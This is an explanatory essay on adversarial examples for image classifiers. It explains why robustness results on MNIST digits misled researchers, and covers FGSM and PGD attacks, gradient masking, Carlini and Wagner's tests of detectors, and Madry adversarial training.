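# MNIST as a Misleading Testbed for Adversarial Robustness

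## Adversarial examples and the pixels of MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, and many people train their first image classifier on it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, a neural network might label an altered handwritten 4 as an 8, even though any person would still read it as a 4. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers published a long series of defenses against such inputs, many of which looked strong on MNIST but proved weak or useless on photographs.

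MNIST robustness results have been misleading for several reasons, which people often confuse. Some reported numbers were wrong because the researchers tested their own models with attacks that were too weak. Others were correct, but only for an attacker restricted to one narrow type of change to an image. Still others were correct but did not carry over to other images, because the defense relied on a property of MNIST digits that photographs lack. Working out which reason applies to a given result takes a little vocabulary and a close look at the pixels.

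### The attacker's rules

A classifier receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 grid, with values from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink). Let x be the image and y its correct label. The attacker wants a second image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier labels as something other than y. An image counts as close if its distance from x, under a chosen distance measure, is at most the perturbation budget ε (epsilon).

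Researchers mostly use four distances to measure changes to an image, three of which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The fourth, ℓ1, adds up the absolute changes.

These distance measures allow very different attacks. Changing one MNIST pixel from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by all four measures, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 forbids it. The same budget permits changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, though the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of that change is 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, reports that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different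 label is less than 9. An ℓ∞ attacker who spreads the change over the whole image can therefore move it about as far, in Euclidean distance, as a typical digit is from the nearest one with a different label.

Carlini and colleagues want every defense to come with such rules, since a claim of robustness without them is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Critics must follow the rules too. If a defense is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, fooling it with a small ℓ∞ change is informative but does not refute the claim. They concede that real attackers do not think in these distances, but justify using them by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

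### The fast gradient sign step and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack that respects an ℓ∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's weights and L the loss, which grows as the network becomes more wrong about y. Training adjusts θ to lower L, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise L. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Taking the sign reduces that rate to its direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the attacker then clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1.

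This crude method works because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in a unit's output. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

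One step is still a blunt instrument, because the loss of a deep network bends, and the direction that looks best at x may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it this way:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

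The superscript t counts steps and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. The projection Π maps a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.05, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, and every gradient step increases it, it goes to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The next step would take it to 0.45, but the projection returns it to 0.35.

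PGD usually starts from a random point inside the allowed set, and a careful attacker runs it from several. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They then used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst images the attack can find against it at each training step.

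### Why a measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Researchers would like to know the share of images for which no allowed change produces an error, but computing that is usually intractable, so they run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. An image that the model misclassifies under attack is certainly vulnerable, but one it gets right may be safe, or the attack may have failed to find an error that exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can lower it but never raise it. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators who run several attacks to count an image as misclassified if any one of them succeeds on it.

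How tight the bound is depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, which a black-box attacker lacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box attacker in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The first knows the architecture and training procedure, trains a substitute model, and makes adversarial examples on it in the hope that they transfer to the target. The second can also send images to the target and see its outputs. A white-box attacker can do all of this too, so white-box attacks should never be less successful than black-box ones.

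An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation that does not attempt one "fundamentally flawed", mainly because of gradient masking. Both attacks above follow the gradient, so if it is zero or points the wrong way, they search poorly, even though adversarial examples may be as close to the input as before.

Rounding is a clear example of gradient masking. If a step before the network turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1, a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters what the network receives. The gradient is then zero, and the sign step has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a simple workaround. The attacker runs the image through the real defense but computes the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. The resulting gradient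 is slightly wrong but usually good enough. The paper used this and related techniques to test nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

Masking can also arise unintentionally. A network trained on fast-gradient-sign examples can reach a low loss by becoming robust, or its loss surface can curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient step barely raises the loss. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by measuring the ratio of the loss from the one-step attack to the loss from a strong iterative attack. In one architecture the ratio was 17% after ordinary training and 0% after training on one-step examples; in another it fell from 25% to 0%. Such a network largely defeats the one-step attack but may be no more robust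 to others. Training on iterative attacks works better but does not always prevent masking. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together that masked their gradients for the last two.

Athalye and colleagues list results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An attack is also failing if its success rate stops rising as the perturbation budget grows, or if it cannot reach 100% with no limit on the perturbation.

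### What the pixels look like

MNIST's makers started with black-and-white images of digits, fitted each one into the 28-by-28 frame and smoothed the edges, which produced the greys. A typical image is blank background and solid ink, with a thin rim of intermediate values along the strokes. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in a footnote that the images are "essentially binary", with each pixel roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink".

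Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. In a separate count, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found about 82% of pixels near 0, 8% near 1, and the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The two counts roughly agree, since spreading a tenth of the pixels evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 would put about 7.5% between 0.2 and 0.8.

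Now give the attacker the usual MNIST budget, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, and let the classifier round every pixel at a cut-off of 0.5 before doing anything else:

- A pixel at 0.05 can rise as far as 0.35. It still rounds to 0.
- A pixel at 0.95 can fall as far as 0.65. It still rounds to 1.
- A pixel at 0.4 can rise to 0.7, and it flips.

The attacker can flip a pixel only if it started within 0.3 of the cut-off, between 0.2 and 0.8. About 6% of pixels, or 47 of 784, fall in that range. Changes to the other 737 have no effect because the rounding step removes them, whereas against an ordinary network changes to all 784 would matter. Most of the 47 sit on the edges of strokes, where a flip makes the line slightly thicker or thinner. Adversarial training on MNIST can produce such cut-offs without anyone writing the rounding step by hand.

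Part of this robustness is real for this distance and budget, because even an attacker with perfect gradients would have only those 47 pixels to work with. The rounding step also masks gradients, so anyone who attacks the model naively will overestimate its robustness.

### Budgets on MNIST and on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the usual next step up from MNIST. It holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. These values are spread across the whole range, including the middle.

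The customary ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight steps. The MNIST budget of 0.3 allows about 76 steps, nearly ten times as many. The justification for this larger budget is that MNIST digits stay legible under more noise. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

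The pixel counts suggest that MNIST is not the harder test, even though its attacker has ten times the budget. If, as a rough approximation, the colour values in photographs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cut-off at 0.5 with a budget of 8/255 would leave about 6% of them open to flipping, the same share as on MNIST. Rounding does much less damage to MNIST, however. A digit in pure black and white is still the same digit, while a photograph loses most of its shading and colour. A defender on MNIST can therefore discard nearly everything the attacker can change without losing much that the classifier needs.

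Researchers recognized MNIST's limits as a test of defenses fairly early. When a defense claimed security on MNIST and another data set, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call MNIST typically a poor choice for studying defenses because its features are "quasi-binary" and its classes are mostly well separated. They used it anyway, reasonably arguing that if defenses built around norm-based distances perform well on any vision task, it is probably this one.

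The protection shrinks as the budget ε grows. At ε = 0.4 an attacker can flip pixels with values between 0.1 and 0.9, which Eykholt and colleagues count as about a tenth of the image, or 78 pixels. Just below 0.5 the attacker can flip every pixel that is not exactly 0 or 1, which is still fewer than 157 pixels. At 0.5 the protection disappears, because every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the midpoint. An attacker with that budget or a larger one can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. Any classifier, whatever its architecture or training method, has to give that square a single label, which is right about one time in ten because the ten classes are roughly equal in size.

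Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend treating an attack as failed if the model appears to beat random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports signs of masked gradients in a model trained with a target budget of 0.5, but none in one trained at 0.4. The grey square may explain the difference. At 0.5 no network can resist every allowed perturbation, so training can reduce the loss only by making the attack less effective.

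## Ten detection methods tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most defenses published by early 2017 failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried the seemingly easier task of detecting these images and refusing to classify them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. They also warned against testing on MNIST alone, because some detectors that held up fairly well there did much worse on CIFAR-10. Some of the failures had nothing to do with MNIST, though, and one detector arguably did better on CIFAR-10.

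### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both and tries to fool them together. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to rely on adversarial examples transferring from another model. To simulate this last attacker, Carlini and Wagner typically split the training images in half, trained one model on each half, and tested adversarial examples built against one model on the other.

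The zero-knowledge test, in which the attacker does not know the detector exists, came first because a detector that fails it will also fail against an attacker who does know. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse on this test than their inventors had believed, largely because the earlier tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method or a similarly simple attack. It caught 81% of images made with Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, and it also flagged 28% of natural images as adversarial.

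*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that a statistical test could distinguish a set of adversarial examples from a set of natural images with high confidence, even when the sets were small. With the stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner found no significant difference with 100 MNIST digits or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Because the test failed on both data sets, the choice of MNIST cannot explain its earlier success.

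### Putting the detector inside the attack

The stronger attack came from Carlini and Wagner's own earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It picks a wrong label t and searches for an image x′ that solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The inner difference is positive as long as some other class outscores t, so lowering ℓ pushes the image towards the wrong label t. The constant κ sets the margin by which t must outscore every other class, and at κ = 0 any lead is enough. The constant c sets the trade-off between changing the label and staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the search stays near the original and never changes the label, and if it is too large, the search ends up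 far from the original. The attacker finds a good value by binary search.

Unlike the attacks described so far, this one has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that works. Because it nearly always finds a change that works, the useful measure is the average ℓ2 length of the change, which was 2.05 for an unprotected MNIST network. Like robust accuracy, this average is only an upper bound.

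Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together by treating "adversarial" as an eleventh class. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's score, positive when it flags the image. They gave the extra class the score (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ and left the ten digit scores unchanged. If the highest digit score is 10, for the digit 8, then a detector score of 0.3 gives the extra class a score of 13, and it wins. A detector score of −0.2 gives the extra class a score of only 8, and the image is still classified as the digit 8. An attacker who makes the chosen digit win among all eleven classes fools both the classifier and the detector. The formula also keeps the new score on a scale similar to the old ones, which matters because the attack balances its objectives with a single constant c.

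One of the ten schemes added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, so attacks on classifiers applied to it directly. Another trained a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of zero-knowledge attacks, respectively, even strong ones. Both failed every time against the perfect-knowledge attacker, who had to increase the average change to the image only from 2.05 to 2.26 and 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%. Neither scheme's original paper had claimed success there, and detecting 70% of adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of natural ones.

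### The blank border

The clearest MNIST artifact appeared in a detector based on principal component analysis, which finds directions in pixel space, called components, and orders them by how much a set of images varies along each. On MNIST, the early components describe strokes that differ a lot from digit to digit, while the images barely vary along the late ones. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed that adversarial changes put abnormal weight on the late components.

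They measured how far an image extends along each component and divided that by the component's usual spread, a step known as whitening. Their detector flagged images whose whitened values had an unusual variance across the late components, which for MNIST were the 700th of 784 onwards. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On MNIST it reached 100% against both the fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack. Every digit altered by the fast gradient sign method had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

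A gap of 10 billion standard deviations is suspicious. Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on MNIST, found the same difference in the late components, and traced it to the way the data set's makers framed the digits. According to LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, the makers scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and then placed it in a 28-by-28 frame with its center of mass in the middle. Yadav and Bottou (2019), who reconstructed the data set's processing in *Cold Case*, reprint a 1994 description with the same figures. (Carlini and Wagner mistakenly give the box as 24 by 24, but this does not affect their argument.) The box covers 400 of the 784 pixels, leaving the other 384 blank.

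Centering by mass shifts the box slightly, so most border pixels contain ink in at least one image. However, *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), a statistics paper that used MNIST as test data, reports that 65 pixels are 0 in all 70,000 images.

A pixel that never varies adds a component with no variance, and these components come last in the ordering. The 65 dead pixels therefore account for 65 of the last 74 components, which Carlini and Wagner found to contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Those 74 components make up most of the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector examined. An ordinary attack adds faint grey to border pixels because nothing discourages it. Whitening then divides that grey by a spread of practically zero, which would explain the 10 billion.

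Adversarial digits do differ from natural ones at the border when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But the detector was picking up an artifact of how the attack alters images with blank margins. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same analysis on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. In their talk on the paper, they presented this as a lesson in separating the artifacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

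Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as well as on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they reported an AUROC of 100% against the fast gradient sign method and 92.8% against the iterative attack. The size of the changes probably explains much of the conflict with Carlini and Wagner's results. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast gradient sign step moved every color value by 10/255, an ℓ2 length of about 2.2 before clipping, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of only 0.169 against an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. The two teams also computed somewhat different statistics from the components. Testing on CIFAR-10 did not expose the detector's weakness because the attacks were still too crude.

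Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the variance within one standard deviation of normal. Their search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They took this as a sign that evasion was difficult, but allowed that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. Carlini and Wagner found an easier method. They changed the image only along the early components, leaving the late ones unchanged, and the detector did not flag the resulting digits.

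That approach also defeated a related defense from *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), which reported halving attack success rates with methods that included giving the classifier only the early components. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, fooling a simple network that saw only the first 25 components took nearly three times as much change to the image as fooling the same network with all 784. But the defended network was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, the standard kind for images. The defense had improved a weak baseline, and adding the same reduction to a convolutional network did not make it harder to fool.

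### Distance from the training images

The detector that most improved robustness on MNIST worked on the network's internal features. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an altered 4 which the network takes for an 8 should still sit some way from genuine 8s. They measured this in the last hidden layer, where the network's representation of an image is most abstract. If φ(x) is the list of values in that layer and Xₜ the set of training images with the predicted label t, the score is

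KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in Xₜ

Each training image contributes close to 1 if its features are near those of x and close to 0 if they are far away, and σ sets how close counts as near. This method is called kernel density estimation. The detector flags x if its score is low, meaning x has few neighbors in the class the network assigned to it.

Feinman and colleagues combined this score with a second one, described below, and reported an overall AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested the two scores separately. On MNIST, the density score caught zero-knowledge attacks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time, although the detector relies on adversarial images scoring lower.

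This is hard to reconcile with the results of Feinman and colleagues, who used a version of Carlini and Wagner's own attack on CIFAR-10 and found that the adversarial image had the *lower* density in 92.4% of cases. The attacks again differed, because Feinman and colleagues used a variant that limits the number of altered pixels. Its changes had an average ℓ2 length of 2.70, many times what the ℓ2 version needs. But length cannot fully explain the disagreement, because another of their attacks, with an average change of only 0.48, still lowered the density 76.4% of the time. The two teams also used different CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner call their result surprising and do not reconcile the figures. I would put more weight on their result, since an attacker is free to choose the shorter change, though the 80% figure may well depend on the network.

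Since the detector did not work on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner mounted their perfect-knowledge attack only on MNIST. They added a second penalty to the search:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + d(x′) ), where d(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

Here m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty d reaches zero once x′ has a higher density than half of the training set, so no sensible threshold would flag it. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example and then moved it until the detector accepted it. This succeeded, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing something wrong with the digits.

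The detector made MNIST harder to attack, at least with this method. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the detector being essentially a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it, running on features from a neural network. Earlier work had shown that a similar distance-based classifier resists adversarial examples on MNIST. They do not explain why the detector fails on photographs, but it seems plausible that digits of one class resemble each other far more than photographs of, say, trucks do. Keeping the training data secret did not help. An attacker who had just 5% of the images, none of which the defender used, did not need to change images more than an attacker with full knowledge did.

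### Asking the network many times

Feinman and colleagues' second score relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network's units at each step. They kept it on after training, so that each run of the network on the same image gives a slightly different answer. A natural image should get much the same answer every time, and they expected an adversarial one to waver. If F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one random run, the uncertainty is

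U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

U is the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes, and is zero if every run agrees. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged any image with U above 0.02. On MNIST, this caught 96% of images made with two simple attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of natural images. The stronger attack also did not take the detector into account, and the detector caught 75% of its images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

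Their first perfect-knowledge attack again built an eleventh class from U(x), but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. An evaluator who stopped there might have reported that the defense was robust. The attack failed because U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked throughout the search.

They then stopped using U. They drew several fixed networks, each with its own random units switched off, and minimized the average of the ordinary loss ℓ over all of them. If all of these networks confidently give the wrong label t, a new random run will very probably give t too, and the uncertainty stays low. This fooled the defense 98% of the time. On MNIST the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered photographs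 still looked identical to the originals.

If the changes were spread evenly over each image, an L2 distance of 3.68 on MNIST would change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.13, or 33 of the 255 steps in an image file. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.1 would change each of the 3,072 color values by about 0.02, or 5 steps.

In relative terms, the dropout detector did considerably better on CIFAR-10, where it increased the change needed to make an adversarial example by a factor of five, compared with 1.8 on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to transfer. Fooling every random version of the network is much like fooling a network the attacker has never seen, and on CIFAR-10 such transferable examples need about four times as much change as ordinary ones. They considered dropout the only one of the ten schemes they had not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction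 for future work.

### Why MNIST alone was not enough

Carlini and Wagner's general claim is that most detectors that raised the cost of an attack on MNIST raised it significantly less on CIFAR-10. Their measurements for the detectors with figures on both look like this:

| Detector | Average ℓ2 change on MNIST (2.05 with no detector) | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | increase under 5% |
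| Separate detector network | 2.31 | increase under 5% |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | failed against an unaware attacker |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | about fivefold increase, to 1.1 |

The evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. In each of the top two rows, the gain is tiny on one dataset and even smaller on the other. Kernel density's gain on MNIST clearly did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Dropout increased the required distortion by a larger factor on CIFAR-10, but the distortion became visible only on MNIST. Visibility is a reasonable standard, since adversarial examples are meant to look innocent, and by that standard both of the stronger detectors look better on MNIST. But fooling the unprotected MNIST classifier already took an ℓ2 change of 2.05, about twelve times what the unprotected CIFAR-10 network needed, so a modest multiple of it is visible while five times the CIFAR-10 change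 is not.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the inventors did not release their code, even when asked. This could explain some of the disagreement with the original results, but a detector that failed against an attack designed for it would still be insecure.

From the schemes that their inventors had evaluated only on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner drew a more specific warning. These typically failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways:

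- The method could not produce an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier in the first place. Dimensionality reduction seems to belong here, because the version its inventors chose discards the spatial layout that convolutional networks need.
- The detector was useless on CIFAR-10 and missed even fast gradient sign images.
- The defense worked to some extent but was even weaker on CIFAR-10 than the other defenses they tested.

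They advised evaluating every new defense on several data sets, and never on MNIST alone. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but expected that researchers might need harder sets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as defenses improved. Later evaluation guidelines also addressed which data sets to use.

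## The Madry network of 2017 and the thresholds it learned

While other groups tried to detect adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues returned to the harder task of classifying them correctly. Their June 2017 paper reported results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST network was much more robust than the CIFAR-10 network, and when they examined its weights, they found that its first layer probably explained much of the difference.

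### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Mądry and colleagues placed an attacker inside that average:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the image x, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, in this case any change of at most ε to each pixel. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Statisticians have studied min-max problems like this since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

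A low enough loss in this formula guarantees robustness. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that gets an image wrong gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the worst loss an attacker can cause on an image is below 0.69, no allowed change makes the network misclassify it.

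In practice, a defender can only estimate the inner maximum by running an attack. If the attack misses the worst change, the guarantee may not hold.

Earlier adversarial training fits the same formula, with the one-step fast gradient sign method as the inner attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. It correctly classified 92.9% of clean test digits, 99.9% of digits altered by the one-step attack, and none of the digits altered by PGD. It scored higher on the one-step attack than on clean digits because that attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can overfit to them. They therefore used PGD for the inner attack.

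The outer step needs some justification. When the weights change, the attacker's best δ changes too, so it is not obvious that a defender can hold δ fixed while adjusting θ. A classic result, Danskin's theorem, says that this works for a small enough step. If δ* is the only change that reaches the inner maximum, then

∇_θ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The toy loss θδ − δ²/2 shows why. At θ = 3, the attacker maximizes the loss by choosing δ = 3, which gives 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1, the maximum loss rises to 4.805. Keeping δ at 3 gives 4.8, so the change in θ alone accounts for 0.300 of the 0.305 increase. As the step in θ gets smaller, the remainder shrinks faster than the step.

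Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds local maxima that may be lower than the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will in practice never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the worst case within some smaller set of changes, so the training step helps against an attacker confined to that set. Their main evidence was that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

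Each training step on MNIST thus requires 40 gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the weights. On CIFAR-10, where the attack had seven steps, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, estimated that adversarial training takes a few days on one graphics card, compared with several hours for ordinary training.

Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave every image the same label after PGD training. Larger ones reached a lower adversarial loss, and the team concluded that robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification.

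### PGD as a stand-in for every gradient attack

An attack is first-order if it relies only on the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues called PGD the "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network robust to PGD should be robust to all other first-order attacks. Their evidence included the finding that many restarts of PGD reached similar final losses at end points about as far apart as random points within the budget. On a straight line between two of these end points, the loss dipped in the middle. The loss surface around an image therefore has many separate peaks, but the ones PGD reaches are similar in height. If any method that climbs the gradient ends on one of these peaks, switching methods should help the attacker little.

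Madry et al. compared robustness to first-order attacks with security in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Since nearly all optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, an attacker limited to them seemed a reasonable standard. They admitted that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

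The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks because it only compares PGD runs with each other. It was also looser on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On the trained MNIST network, 100 steps of PGD left 91.8% of test images correctly classified with a single start and 89.3% with 20 starts. The extra starts therefore led the network to misclassify 250 more of the 10,000 test images.

The conjecture has nonetheless held up well for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. By late 2018, according to Zheng and colleagues, accuracy under attack stood at 88.79% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10, each within about a point of what Mądry and colleagues had first reported. Submissions to the group's public contest, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), lowered the contest network's accuracy only from 89.62% to 88.00% up to 2021.

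Mądry and colleagues also argued, less securely, that robustness to PGD should protect even more strongly against attackers without access to gradients, because those attackers are weaker still. That follows only if the gradients lead towards adversarial examples. On their own MNIST network the gradients do so for ℓ∞ changes, but for ℓ2 changes an attack that ignored gradients did much better than PGD, as they acknowledged in a later version of the paper.

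### 89% on digits, 46% on photographs

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2-by-2 max pooling, and then a layer of 1,024 units. Training used ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, the same architecture had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method. The CIFAR-10 network was much larger, a ResNet widened tenfold, and was trained with ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. The table gives the share of test images that the two PGD-trained networks classified correctly, as published between 2017 and 2019.

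| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD examples from an independently trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

In both columns, PGD beats the one-step attack and white-box attacks beat transferred ones, so neither column shows the usual signs of a failing gradient attack. Part of the gap between the two strongest MNIST attacks may come from the limit on how far the steps can move a pixel. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, so a pixel that starts at the bottom of its allowed range cannot reach the top, 0.6 away. More steps and more starting points both reduce this problem.

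Adversarial training clearly helped on photographs, since the same wide CIFAR-10 network kept only 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD after ordinary training. But adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more than it did on MNIST, from 95.2% to 87.3% compared with a drop of 0.4 points. The attack then removed nearly half of the remaining accuracy. The MNIST network lost only about a tenth of its accuracy to an attack allowed perturbations nearly ten times as large.

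### Three working filters out of 32

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with two PGD-trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. A filter in the first layer normally computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, 5 by 5 in this architecture, and adds a constant called the bias. A step called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. In both robust networks, only 3 of the 32 filters did any work, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter reads one pixel x and computes

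ReLU(αx − β) = max(0, αx − β)

where α is the weight and −β the bias. The first layer has turned into a set of thresholds, each producing zero for every pixel below its cut-off.

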